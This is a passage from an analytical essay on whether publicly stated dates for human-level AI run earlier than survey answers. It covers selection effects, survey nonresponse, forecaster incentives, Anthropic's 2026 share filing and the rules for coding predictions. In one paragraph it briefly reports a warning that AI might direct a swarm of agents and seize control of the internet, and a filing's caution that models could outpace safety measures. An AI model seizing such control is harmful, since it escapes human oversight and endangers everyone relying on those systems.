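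After the early 1970s, when researchers had seen their field's first predictions fail, people almost stopped publishing dates. The search behind the MIRI dataset found only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computer power to the point where it might match the brain's. Michie's poll collected 63 dates in one year of that period, so many researchers could give a date when asked, though almost none of them published one.

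This is good evidence that people who publish dates are unusual, but weaker evidence that their dates are early, since three predictions are too few for a useful median. A direct test would be to ask respondents in a single survey whether they had ever published a date, and compare the answers of those who had and those who hadn't. Everyone would be answering the same question, and their fields would be on record. AI Impacts' comparison used separate groups of people, so it could not isolate the effect of speaking publicly.

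### Who made the 65 predictions?

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' edited dataset into four groups and concluded that the predictions were "not particularly diverse". About 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

| Group | Count in the study | Share of 65 |
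|---|---|---|
| Earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 | 8% |
| Futurists of the 1990s | 18 | 28% |
| Kruel's interviewees | 23 | 35% |
| Other | 29 (probably should be 19) | 29% if 19 |

The counts in the study add up to 75, but Muehlhauser gives a total of 65 and a share of about 70% for the first three. Those three total 46, which is 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75. The last count, 29, is therefore most likely a misprint for 19.

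By Muehlhauser's count, 23 of the "public statements" were replies to Kruel's nearly standard set of questions, and he found it tempting to treat the interviews as a survey. According to AI Impacts' page on the interviews, the dataset includes 27 of the interviewees, four more than Muehlhauser counted. Later edits may have removed the extra four, or Muehlhauser may have placed them among the 1990s futurists.

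Kruel's interviewees could still decline, but they didn't have to decide for themselves that AI timelines were worth raising. Selection into speaking should be strongest at that decision. If all 23 interviewees are among the 41 speakers since 2000, at most 18 of the speakers raised the subject themselves.

Suppose an interviewer had approached a representative sample of 23 researchers from the invented field of 1,000, and another 18 had volunteered at the rates in the table. About 38% of these 41 "speakers" would expect AI in 2035, which is no longer a majority. Their median would be 2050, the same as in the survey, so the 15-year gap would vanish. With more varied dates, the gap would probably only shrink. Kruel's interviewees were not a representative sample, but his interviews could still have hidden much of the effect that AI Impacts was trying to measure.

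Another problem is that the 18 futurists didn't arrive at their dates independently. They discussed transhumanism and the technological singularity on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or regularly spoke or corresponded with people who did. Because they had debated the question with each other for years, their 18 predictions carry less information than 18 from strangers. Matching by field doesn't solve this, because the group probably spans more than one of AI Impacts' categories. AI Impacts counted only 14 futurists, eight before 2000 and six since, so some of Muehlhauser's 18 are probably among its AGI researchers or "other" speakers.

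The people who assembled the collection may have added to the selection effect. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had also created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser thinks collectors with other social networks, such as people from the machine learning community, might have found a fairly different set of predictions.

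A collector's habits can have the same effect as speakers' choices. If all 1,000 researchers in the example had published their dates, but a collector found only 20% of the earliest dates, 8% of the middle ones and 4% of the latest, the collection would again have 92 entries and a median of 2035. Someone with only the collection could not tell whether the speakers or the collector had caused this result.

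### Selection among survey respondents

Surveys miss people too, because many of those invited don't respond. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 ESPAI, which had 352 respondents and a response rate of about 21%. The rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. A fourth survey, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

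These rates are not unusually low. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), a defense of the ESPAI's methods by Katja Grace, cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%. Surveys with more than 20,000 invitations, about as many as the 2023 ESPAI sent, had an expected rate of around 10%. A more recent survey of AI researchers with similar recruiting methods had a rate of 4%.

A typical response rate doesn't rule out bias. The error in a survey's average equals the share of people who don't respond, multiplied by the difference between the average answers of respondents and non-respondents. If respondents expect AI ten years earlier than non-respondents, the average is 8.5 years too early at a 15% response rate and 7.9 years too early at 21%. If the two groups would give the same average, there is no error at either rate.

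Researchers who agree to be interviewed may differ from those who don't mainly in traits that have no obvious connection with when they expect AI to arrive. Vael Gates, who interviewed AI researchers as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, recalled that the response rate among authors from two leading conferences was usually under 5%. Gates thought those who responded were more likely to be sociable, to have time to spare, and to want to talk about their work, help out or earn the payment.

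In the invented field, uneven response rates would shift the survey median to a later date more easily than to an earlier one. The median would fall from 2050 to 2035 only if researchers who expect AI in 2035 responded at more than three times the rate of everyone else, such as 31% against 10%. But it would rise to 2080 if those who expect AI in 2080 responded at just 1.25 times the rate of everyone else. A survey that slightly over-represents skeptics could therefore create a gap even if public statements were representative.

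### How AI Impacts checked for participation bias

Grace and colleagues published several tests of the 2023 survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. In the main test, they used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, citations, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia. They then checked whether these characteristics were associated with respondents' answers about HLMI.

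| Group | Participation | Association with answers about HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | No significant one reported |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | No significant effect of citations on dates |
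| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | HLMI 11 years earlier, for those with undergraduate degrees from Asia |

Only the result for Asia clearly affects dates. AI Impacts points out that it makes the survey's dates too late, because the people who respond less often also expect HLMI sooner. About 39% of the respondents who gave dates and a region had studied in Asia as undergraduates. If such people responded at 84% of the base rate, their true share was about 46%. Their dates are 11 years earlier, so adding the missing seven percentage points would move the average about 0.8 years earlier and reduce the gap by less than a year. This estimate is only approximate because the journal article gives the 84% for people "in Asia", while AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives it for people who studied there.

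The main weakness of this test is that it compares demographics, while the concern is about opinions. Suppose that in every region and every type of job, people who expected AI soon were three times as likely to respond. Respondents and non-respondents would look identical on every measure, but the survey's dates would still be much too early.

AI Impacts replies that few people knew enough about the survey for their opinions to affect whether they took part. Of the 3,270 people who opened it in 2023, 492 (15%) left without answering anything. Respondents answered each of the ordinary questions 96% of the time on average. The question they skipped most was about a date, the number of years until machines could fully automate the job of AI researcher, but only 10% skipped it. If the 492 people who left had all expected HLMI later than the median respondent, the median for everyone who opened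 the survey would be at about the 59th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received.

Others may have refused before opening the survey. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up roughly 10% of non-respondents, though Grace thinks this is unlikely. Ten percent would be about 1,570 people, or 8.5% of everyone invited. Even if they all expected HLMI later than the median respondent, and the remaining non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be only at about the 55th percentile of the answers.

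The vague invitation protects the survey's results on risk from self-selection better than its results on dates. Much of the *FAQ* responds to the charge that people who worry about human extinction were more likely to take part, and the invitation didn't mention risk. But it did give the topic as "the future of AI progress", which fits a survey about timelines and could have attracted or put off people with strong views on how soon AI will arrive. Only a small share of respondents had thought a great deal about timing, which limits how many enthusiasts could have taken part but doesn't show how many skeptics declined because of the topic.

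### What non-respondents thought

One skeptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, explained why he refused to answer a survey about human-level AI. He had been a keynote speaker at a 2011 conference whose participants later received the survey. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, quote his reply: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. Although he had spoken publicly about AI for decades and criticized AI research in print since 1965, he gave the survey no date.

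Müller and Bostrom then tried to find out what other non-respondents believed, a more direct test than comparing demographics. They randomly chose 11 from the conference group and 17 from a group of leading AI researchers, and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three replied. The one from the conference group expected human-level AI later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. The two leading researchers expected it earlier than both their group's median and mean.

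The paper found no evidence that non-respondents expect AI later, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgment. The other 25 people did not answer even when pressed, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's view of the questionnaire would probably have been among them.

Neither set of tests covers the six surveys in AI Impacts' 2015 comparison. Several of these surveys polled people who had traveled to a conference about AGI or its effects, which is a much stronger form of selection than publishing a paper at a machine learning conference. If enthusiastic attendees were also more likely to respond, the survey dates would be too early, and the real gap between speakers and their whole field would be larger than the comparison shows.

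## Do incentives make public dates earlier?

Incentives probably make some public dates earlier, but the best evidence comes from other fields, and much of it concerns forecasts that are extreme in either direction. The closest parallel to giving earlier AI dates in public is that stock analysts became less optimistic when their research became anonymous. People in AI have had reasons both to exaggerate and to keep quiet.

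### Speaking and shading

Incentives can affect whether someone makes a public prediction (selection into speaking) and which date they give (shading). Selection produced a 15-year gap in the invented field of 1,000 honest researchers.

Suppose a researcher says on a podcast that human-level AI will arrive in 2032, but writes 2040 in an anonymous questionnaire the same week. She has moved her public date eight years earlier. Now suppose she gives 2040 both times, but her colleagues who expect 2070 answer the questionnaire and never go on podcasts. The public dates will still be earlier than the survey's, even though nobody has changed their date for the public.

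Medians for two groups can't distinguish these cases. The only way to isolate shading is to compare the same person's public and private dates for the same definition of AI. Both dates must be given at about the same time, because people revise them. Alexander Kruel's interviews could have become such a test if someone had asked the same experts his questions again a few weeks later, this time anonymously. AI Impacts had no private answers to compare with its public ones, so its comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to shading.

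People can shade their public dates earlier without lying. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045 can truthfully tell a reporter that AI could arrive by 2030.

### Novelty and concern

AI Impacts gives two reasons why people with some views would speak up more. The first is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't hold. Its example is that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. Books and articles are supposed to be interesting, so people with unusual views about AI dates have more reason to write them.

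As AI Impacts acknowledges, novelty should favor very late dates as well as very early ones. If people at both extremes are equally eager to speak, the public median moves toward whichever extreme has more people. In a field with more unusually late views than unusually early ones, novelty alone would make the dates in public statements later than those in survey answers.

The audience also affects which dates seem novel. Readers who have never thought about human-level AI may be surprised by any date within their lifetimes, while those who often hear company leaders predict powerful AI within a few years may be more surprised by 2080. Any effect of novelty on the gap could therefore have changed since 2015, or even reversed.

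The second argument is that people worry more about events they expect soon. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to discuss its effects than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers are probably more interested in alarming claims. Unlike novelty, this favors only early dates, so it better explains a positive gap.

A publisher's interest can also change a date without the speaker's involvement. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. According to Coefficient Giving, Minsky vehemently denied saying so and later called the quotation "made up". If he was right, the reporter's incentive produced the date.

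### Do surveys avoid these incentives?

AI Impacts argues that such effects should be much weaker in surveys, partly because surveys are anonymous and take little effort to answer, and because people join before they see the questions.

Of these, only anonymity directly reduces the incentive to shade an answer. People who want to be known for a view gain little from an anonymous answer, so they have less reason to change it. But not every survey in the 2015 comparison was anonymous. Kruel published his interviewees' answers under their names, and his interviews supply two of the seven rows in AI Impacts' table.

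An anonymous respondent might still want to influence the published result, but has little reason to try in a large survey. In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,714 people answered the main question about dates. If one of them had replaced a late date with a very early one, the median would have moved by at most one place in the ranking of answers. One place matters more in a survey of 21 people, such as the one at the AGI-09 conference.

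Survey answers can be strategic too. In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) documented strategic incentives in surveys of professional forecasters and concluded that the reported forecasts differ from the forecasters' true expectations. Survey answers therefore can't be assumed to match private beliefs. This problem is probably small in the ESPAI, since most machine learning researchers don't sell forecasts. It may be larger for the few who have already published a date and want to be consistent. If they repeat that date in an anonymous survey, even comparing the same person's public and survey answers will understate how far the public date differs from what they believe.

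The effort required mainly affects who takes part. AI Impacts contrasts answering a questionnaire with writing a book, but the contrast is much weaker for a remark in an interview, which takes less time than a survey. Most researchers don't make such remarks because no reporter asks them, so reporters' choices matter more than the effort of speaking.

Surveys also reduce selection when people agree to take part before seeing the questions, though Kruel's interviews lack this protection too. Agreeing first has no effect on whether people shade their dates in any survey, because they have read the question by the time they choose a date.

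### Economic forecasters who need publicity

Economic forecasters make the same kind of prediction every year and soon learn the result, so researchers can study their incentives in more detail. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum set out to explain why many forecasters regularly stray far from the average forecast, even though it is public and more accurate than almost any single forecaster.

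Their explanation is that employers pay forecasters both for accuracy and for the publicity that comes from being right when others were wrong. In their model, a forecaster who predicts growth of x expects to earn

w − s(µ − x)² + bP · f(x)/n(x)

Here w is a base wage and µ is the average outcome everyone expects. The second term is the penalty for expected inaccuracy, and s sets its size. P is the value of the publicity for a correct forecast, f(x) is the probability that growth turns out to be x, and n(x) is the number of people who predict x and would share the credit. The size of the publicity bonus depends on b.

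Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2% and a 25% chance each of being 1% or 3%. If employers reward only accuracy, all 100 predict 2%. If employers reward only publicity, which is split equally among the forecasters who turn out to be right, 50 predict 2%, 25 predict 1% and 25 predict 3%. Nobody can then gain by switching, since each forecaster already expects a hundredth of the publicity. Half of them publicly predict a number they don't consider the most likely, but the average forecast is still 2%.

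Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of the next year's US economic growth, made by 129 firms and published between 1976 and 1995 in *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. This newsletter names its participants and honors the most accurate each year. Independent forecasters, such as consultants, have the most to gain from press attention. Their forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning. The type of firm explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus.

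Departing from the consensus usually made forecasts less accurate. Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. Four beat it in the first half and ten in the second, but none beat it in both.

The authors call this evidence of strategic forecasting indirect. Independent forecasters may have used different methods or been more overconfident, and nobody recorded what they privately believed. *Blue Chip* is a survey, so the study doesn't compare surveys with public statements. It suggests that forecasters can benefit from publicity in a survey that names them, much as they can in an interview.

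The main limitation of this evidence for AI dates is that it shows little sign of incentives pushing forecasts in a particular direction. The type of firm explained less than 1% of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus. If AI speakers behaved the same way, their public dates would be more spread out than their private ones, but the median might not change.

AI dates differ from growth forecasts in one way that could give the model a direction. Every growth forecaster learns the result a year later, whereas someone who correctly predicts AI for 2080 may not live to get the credit. Suppose 100 speakers agree on the chances below, care only about publicity, and value credit less the longer they must wait for it (the numbers are invented):

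| Arrival year | Chance everyone assigns | Value of credit for being right | Speakers who name this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 25% | 100% of P | 53 |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% of P | 42 |
| 2080 | 25% | 10% of P | 5 |

All 100 speakers have a private median of 2050, but their median public date is 2035. If credit were worth the same in every year, 25 would name 2035, 50 would name 2050 and 25 would name 2080, so the public median would also be 2050. But a speaker who names an early date can also be proved wrong sooner. If a visible miss loses as much credit as a success earns, the advantage of early dates shrinks or disappears.

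Laster and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lose little by being wrong, at least in economics. Newspapers and newsletters need forecasters to keep participating, so they have reasons to celebrate the best performer and not to draw attention to the worst. Laster and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they call the "Rolodex hypothesis", that forecasters benefit from being extreme whether or not their forecasts come true, because journalists looking for a range of views will call a reliable optimist or pessimist. This hypothesis may fit AI better than their own model, since reporters were quoting people on human-level AI for decades before any predicted date could prove right.

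Reputation may matter less to people who are already well known. Lamont (2002) found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that economic forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. If the same is true in AI, the famous researchers whom reporters call first would be the most willing to give unusual dates. But "radical" again means far from the consensus, so those dates could be either early or late.

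### Analysts and pundits

Some incentives push forecasts in a known direction. Laster and colleagues cite the economist Takatoshi Ito's finding that exchange-rate forecasts leaned toward outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. Their own study found little sign of this, but they warned that their categories mixed firms that gain from strong growth with firms that don't. An AI company resembles an exporter hoping for a favorable exchange rate, since it gains if investors and customers expect powerful AI soon.

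The best evidence on anonymity comes from stock analysts. Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* uses a natural experiment at Thomson Reuters, where some analysts' research became anonymous. Their earnings forecasts then became less optimistic and more accurate relative to those of analysts who were still named. The effect was stronger for analysts who were hard to identify from other sources, as expected if anonymity caused the change. Lin concludes that anonymity reduced the pressure from brokerage houses to please clients.

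This study is fairly close to the test needed for AI dates, because it compares forecasts before and after a change in anonymity and has a control group. It shows that naming the forecaster can make a forecast more optimistic, and that named forecasts aren't necessarily more careful than anonymous ones. The result should apply best to people with an employer or investors to please, such as executives at AI companies, and less to professors with secure jobs, who have no obvious equivalent of the brokerage's clients.

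In the Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, Philip Tetlock describes two views of how the media choose among forecasters. The hopeful view is that competition for media attention weeds out bad forecasters, and the skeptical view is that the media cater to popular prejudices. He concluded from his 20-year study of political experts that the skeptics were closer to the truth. According to notes on his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position, on a scale of 0 to 10.

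The study covered 284 experts and about 82,000 predictions. According to a newspaper summary reproduced by Marquette University Law School, fame was the only consistent predictor of accuracy, and famous experts did worse than unknown ones. "Only" is too strong, because Tetlock also found that style of thinking mattered. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, he says that "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea, had clearly worse records than "foxes", who draw on many. He adds that hedgehogs would still be over-represented among the people who made the most spectacularly farsighted predictions.

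The experts gave these ratings to a researcher, not to a television audience, so it is unlikely that the famous ones did poorly because they shaded their views for the public. Instead, the media seem to select people whose private opinions are already more extreme or more confident. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Tetlock's own explanation is that more famous forecasters make more overblown forecasts.

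This evidence supports the idea that public AI dates are unusual partly because reporters and publishers choose whom to feature. It can't show that the dates are too early, because the media also like guests who confidently predict that AI will never match people. Most of Tetlock's questions were about events that would soon be settled, so the media had some chance to learn who was reliable. They have had much less chance to learn this about people who predict human-level AI.

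### Funding and company interests

Patrick Winston, who then headed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" (quoted by Coefficient Giving). This is an insider's admission about the whole field, but it concerns claims for AI in general rather than arrival dates in particular. If Winston meant the 1970s, when researchers published almost no dates for human-level AI, the exaggeration must have taken other forms, such as promises about particular programs.

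The sums are now much larger. Anthropic filed papers in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (Ortutay and Condon, 2026) reported that the sale could add billions of dollars to the wealth of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister and co-founder, Daniela. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion earlier in the year, while it was still making losses. That valuation makes sense only if AI becomes far more useful, and an early date for powerful AI helps to justify it.

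It is harder to show that this interest changes what executives say. A few weeks before the filing, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should slow the development of the most advanced models, which someone who only wanted to raise the share price would be unlikely to do. But *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, so the same statement could be both a sincere warning and good marketing. A speaker's financial interest is therefore a reason to look for other evidence about the date, but it does not prove that the date is wrong.

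### Interviews and a securities filing

The filing is a rare chance to compare leaders' remarks with a document that has legal consequences. In May 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. In September, as Ortutay recounts, Amodei warned that in six months to a year AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. Both attached a time to a dramatic claim, though neither was predicting human-level AI as such.

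In the filing, Anthropic describes the same kind of acceleration as a possibility. Ortutay reports Anthropic's warning that its models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes a passage in which the company says it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". Neither passage gives a year or a probability.

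The filing doesn't show that the leaders privately expect slower progress. A company selling shares has to tell investors what could go wrong, but it doesn't have to say when, and a dated forecast might expose it to lawsuits if the date proved wrong. The filing is also a company statement that lawyers reviewed, whereas Clark gave a personal opinion, so comparing the two doesn't show how one person's public and private views differ.

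Readers have also disagreed about whether Anthropic made AI sound more or less dangerous than it believes. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. The risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down the danger to sound as normal as possible. Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was judging the filing against what Anthropic usually says about danger.

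Mowshowitz also concluded that the core business plan in the filing is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. That fits Clark's prediction. If Mowshowitz is right, the filing is evidence that the leaders are sincere about the direction of progress, but not that they are sincere about any particular year.

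### Reasons to give a later date, or none

Companies have reasons to make AI sound less disruptive. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident at any leading AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. It also listed local opposition to data centers as a risk to its business. An executive might therefore stress early dates to investors and avoid them when speaking to regulators or to people worried about their jobs. If so, the dates in a collection of public statements would depend partly on which audiences those statements were made to.

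For much of AI's history, researchers had more to fear from ridicule. The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Saying that human-level AI was near could damage a researcher's career, while saying it was centuries away carried little risk. Researchers who expected it soon could have stayed quiet or given later dates. Either would make the publicly stated dates later and shrink the gap.

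McDermott and other senior researchers, recalling the field's early failed predictions, warned at a 1984 panel that inflated expectations could end in disaster, and they coined the term "AI winter" for that disaster. They urged their colleagues to discipline themselves. Such a warning makes sense if speakers get most of the attention or money that a bold claim brings, while everyone in the field shares the harm when it fails.

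Forecasters can avoid a visible miss by giving a range so wide that it can hardly be wrong. In 1977 John McCarthy said that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". They can also revise a date before it arrives. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978, but by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Good may simply have changed his mind, but 1978 was no longer his forecast when that year came.

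These pressures varied by period and speaker, so a single correction for incentives is hard to justify. Caution probably mattered most among academics after the early 1970s. Commercial interests matter most for company leaders now, and few of the speakers in AI Impacts' 2015 comparison were company leaders.

### Do lab leaders know something others don't?

Lab leaders could also give earlier dates in good faith, because they see models that the public hasn't seen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues from the company's own experience, describing how staff moved from writing all their code by hand to working with AI agents that write entire files. Fortune (2026), citing the same account, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Someone who had watched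 that happen might reasonably expect human-level AI sooner than a researcher who had only used the released products.

This advantage should be temporary, at least where it comes from seeing a model early. If a company releases a model six months after its leaders first use it, outsiders can then see the same abilities and update their dates, so a difference of many years should narrow. If it doesn't, early access can't be the whole explanation. Leaders may have a more lasting advantage in knowing how much AI speeds up their own research, which outsiders can't learn by using a product. The published figures on code are only a partial substitute, because the company chose which ones to release and more code doesn't necessarily mean faster research.

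A survey of the companies' other employees could help show whether the leaders' public dates reflect inside knowledge or shading. Many engineers see the same unreleased models but get no publicity from an anonymous answer. If their dates matched their leaders' public ones, the leaders would probably not be shading theirs. Sacher and colleagues' survey of Anthropic staff points that way, since it shows that expectations of rapid progress extend well beyond the executives. But it can't show where those expectations came from, and employees who own shares have some of the same financial interests as their leaders.

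## Does the way statements are recorded shift their dates?

The way statements are recorded probably shifts their dates by several years, but the errors go in both directions. Survey organizers fix the form of an answer in advance, but people who collect public statements have to turn each speaker's words into a year. AI Impacts' method tends to make statement dates too late, which hides part of any gap between them and later survey dates. Collectors also tend to miss statements that AI will *not* have arrived by a given year, which makes the remaining dates too early and can create a gap where there is none.

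### Turning a sentence into a year

For each statement, AI Impacts recorded a minPY (the earliest year by which the words imply that AI is more likely than not), a maximum improbable year, or maxIY (the latest year at which they imply that it is still less likely than not), or both. AI Impacts illustrates the rule with sentences like these:

| Statement | minPY | maxIY | What it implies about the speaker's 50% year |
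|---|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive in about 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | Close to 2045 |
| AI will not be here by 2080 | None | 2080 | Later than 2080 |
| AI will obviously exist before 3000 | 3000 | None | No later than 3000, and probably much earlier |

minPY is an upper limit on a speaker's own 50% year. Anyone who sincerely says that AI will exist by some year must think it at least as likely as not by then, but may think the same of a much earlier year. AI Impacts gives the example of a person who considers AI more likely than not by 2020. If asked whether there will be AI in 2060, this person will say yes, and the dataset will show 2060.

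Survey respondents usually gave the 50% year itself, so this difference can hide a gap. Suppose five researchers have 50% years of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2100. In a survey, their median is 2040. Suppose a reporter then asks each of them whether AI will exist by 2050. Three say yes, and each gets a minPY of 2050. The median minPY is 2050, ten years later than the survey median, although the same people answered honestly both times. If a similar group publicly gave dates ten years earlier than they believed, this error could cancel that shift, and the measured gap would be zero.

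The upper limit holds only if the coder interprets the statement correctly. If someone says only that AI "could" arrive by 2030, a coder who enters 2030 as the minPY has probably recorded too early a date.

Coders can also easily overlook the conditions attached to a prediction. In a 1959 report quoted by Coefficient Giving, I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one within 100 years. He thought this condition was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. A coder might record his prediction as 1979. But if "odds on" meant 60%, and 20 years was the middle of Good's range, he gave such a machine only a 30% chance of existing by 1979, and the year by which he gave it a 50% chance would have been later.

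### Armstrong's rule

Stuart Armstrong had coded the original collection differently, giving each statement a single "median" date. If a speaker gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, rounded down. If a speaker gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. When someone predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it. He expected this to cause little overall bias because both kinds of prediction were rare and about equally common.

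The hardest cases were phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century", which can describe either a range or an end date. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and judged each one. If someone said "within thirty years" in 2000, he could have entered 2015 or 2030, but the minPY would be 2030.

Armstrong's rule of taking midpoints could record "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" as dates 50 years apart. AI Impacts objected that people who use these phrases probably don't mean such different dates, which is a good reason not to take midpoints automatically. But if someone says "within 100 years" to mean that it certainly won't take longer, their 50% year is well before the end date, and the midpoint may be closer to it. The wording alone often doesn't show which the speaker meant.

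AI Impacts published summary figures under both rules:

| Coding | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's dates, original dataset | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's dates, edited dataset | 2030 | 2046 |
| minPY, edited dataset | 2037 | 2067 |
| maxIY, edited dataset | 2033 | 2067 |

Changing the rule moved the median from 2030 to 2037, nearly as much as the reported gap of a decade. When AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 entries to 65, the median under Armstrong's rule did not change. The means moved much further, but a few extremely late dates strongly affect them.

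If Armstrong's rule made every group's median seven years earlier, the four numerical gaps in the 2015 table would average about 17 years instead of 10. The actual change would probably be smaller, at least for AGI researchers and other AI researchers, because Alexander Kruel had interviewed most of the speakers in those two groups. He asked for a 50% year, which is recorded the same way under both rules.

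### Reverse predictions

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kurzweil maintained that one would and Kapor believed that none would. The formal bet used Kapor's statement, which *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) quotes as "By 2029 no computer — or machine intelligence — will have passed the Turing test."

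AI Impacts found that the original MIRI dataset treated Kurzweil as having made a prediction, but not Kapor. The two men had expressed opposite views about whether AI would arrive by 2029, and the dataset included only the view that it would. In a survey that asked for the probability of AI by 2029, Kapor's low number would have counted as much as Kurzweil's high one.

The dataset also contained several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The collectors entered the "within 70 years" answers as predictions and ignored the rest.

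AI Impacts does not identify the group, but it may be one that the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* questioned for its June 2008 issue about the technological singularity. According to *The Singularity* (2008), a blog post about the issue, the magazine sought the opinions of ten scientists and technologists, including Steven Pinker, Gordon Moore and Douglas Hofstadter. Only three thought the singularity would occur within 70 years: the modeler John Casti, the software entrepreneur Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman of the nonprofit Benetech.

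If this was the group, the dataset gained three predictions for 2078 and left out seven people who expected the singularity later or not at all. The median for all ten people was after 2078, so the three entries can be too early as a record of the group. They could also be decades too late for the three people themselves, because anyone who said yes might have expected the singularity much sooner, perhaps by 2040.

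AI Impacts points out that this method makes the recorded dates depend mostly on the year in the question. If the magazine had asked about the next 20 years, the dataset would have listed an estimate of 20 years for anyone who said yes.

AI Impacts says it has at least partly fixed the problem in its edited dataset. But its rule gives a statement such as Kapor's only a maxIY, and its comparison with surveys used only minPYs, so restoring his statement to the dataset would not change the gap.

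For the same reason, the median minPY is not an upper limit for a whole group, even though each minPY is an upper limit for one speaker. Suppose one person says AI will arrive by 2030, another says by 2040, and three others say only that it won't arrive by 2060. The median minPY is 2035, but the group's median 50% year is later than 2060, because three of the five expect AI after that. AI Impacts describes its graph of minPYs as an upper bound on when people think AI is more likely than not, which is true only of people whose statements include a minPY.

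Collections of public statements probably miss more skeptics from the early decades, when more of them gave no year. *AI timeline predictions* reports that the collection has no prediction from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away, although 41% of respondents to Michie's 1972 poll expected it to take longer than that. Armstrong suggested that skeptics later became less likely to call AI impossible and more likely to say that it would take a century or two. Fewer skeptics should therefore be missing from AI Impacts' comparison, which uses statements from 2000 onward.

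### Ten books about 2050

Even collectors who don't ignore reverse predictions can't record the ones that nobody wrote down. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, who each expect AI in a different decade of the 21st century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it because it is part of the world they are describing, while the others have no particular reason to.

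Suppose the ten dates are 2005, 2015 and so on up to 2095, so the true median is 2050. If a collector finds dates only in the first five books (2005 to 2045), the median of the collected dates is 2025. That is 25 years too early, even though every author was honest and the collector read every book.

The size of this error depends on what the books are about and on what the authors write. An author might describe life with AI in 2050 without saying when it arrived, in which case the minPY would be 2050. The table gives the recorded median for books about four different years, if the same ten people write them:

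| Year the books are about | Authors who mention AI | Median if they give their own dates | Median minPY if they only describe that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 | 2015 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 5 | 2025 | 2050 |
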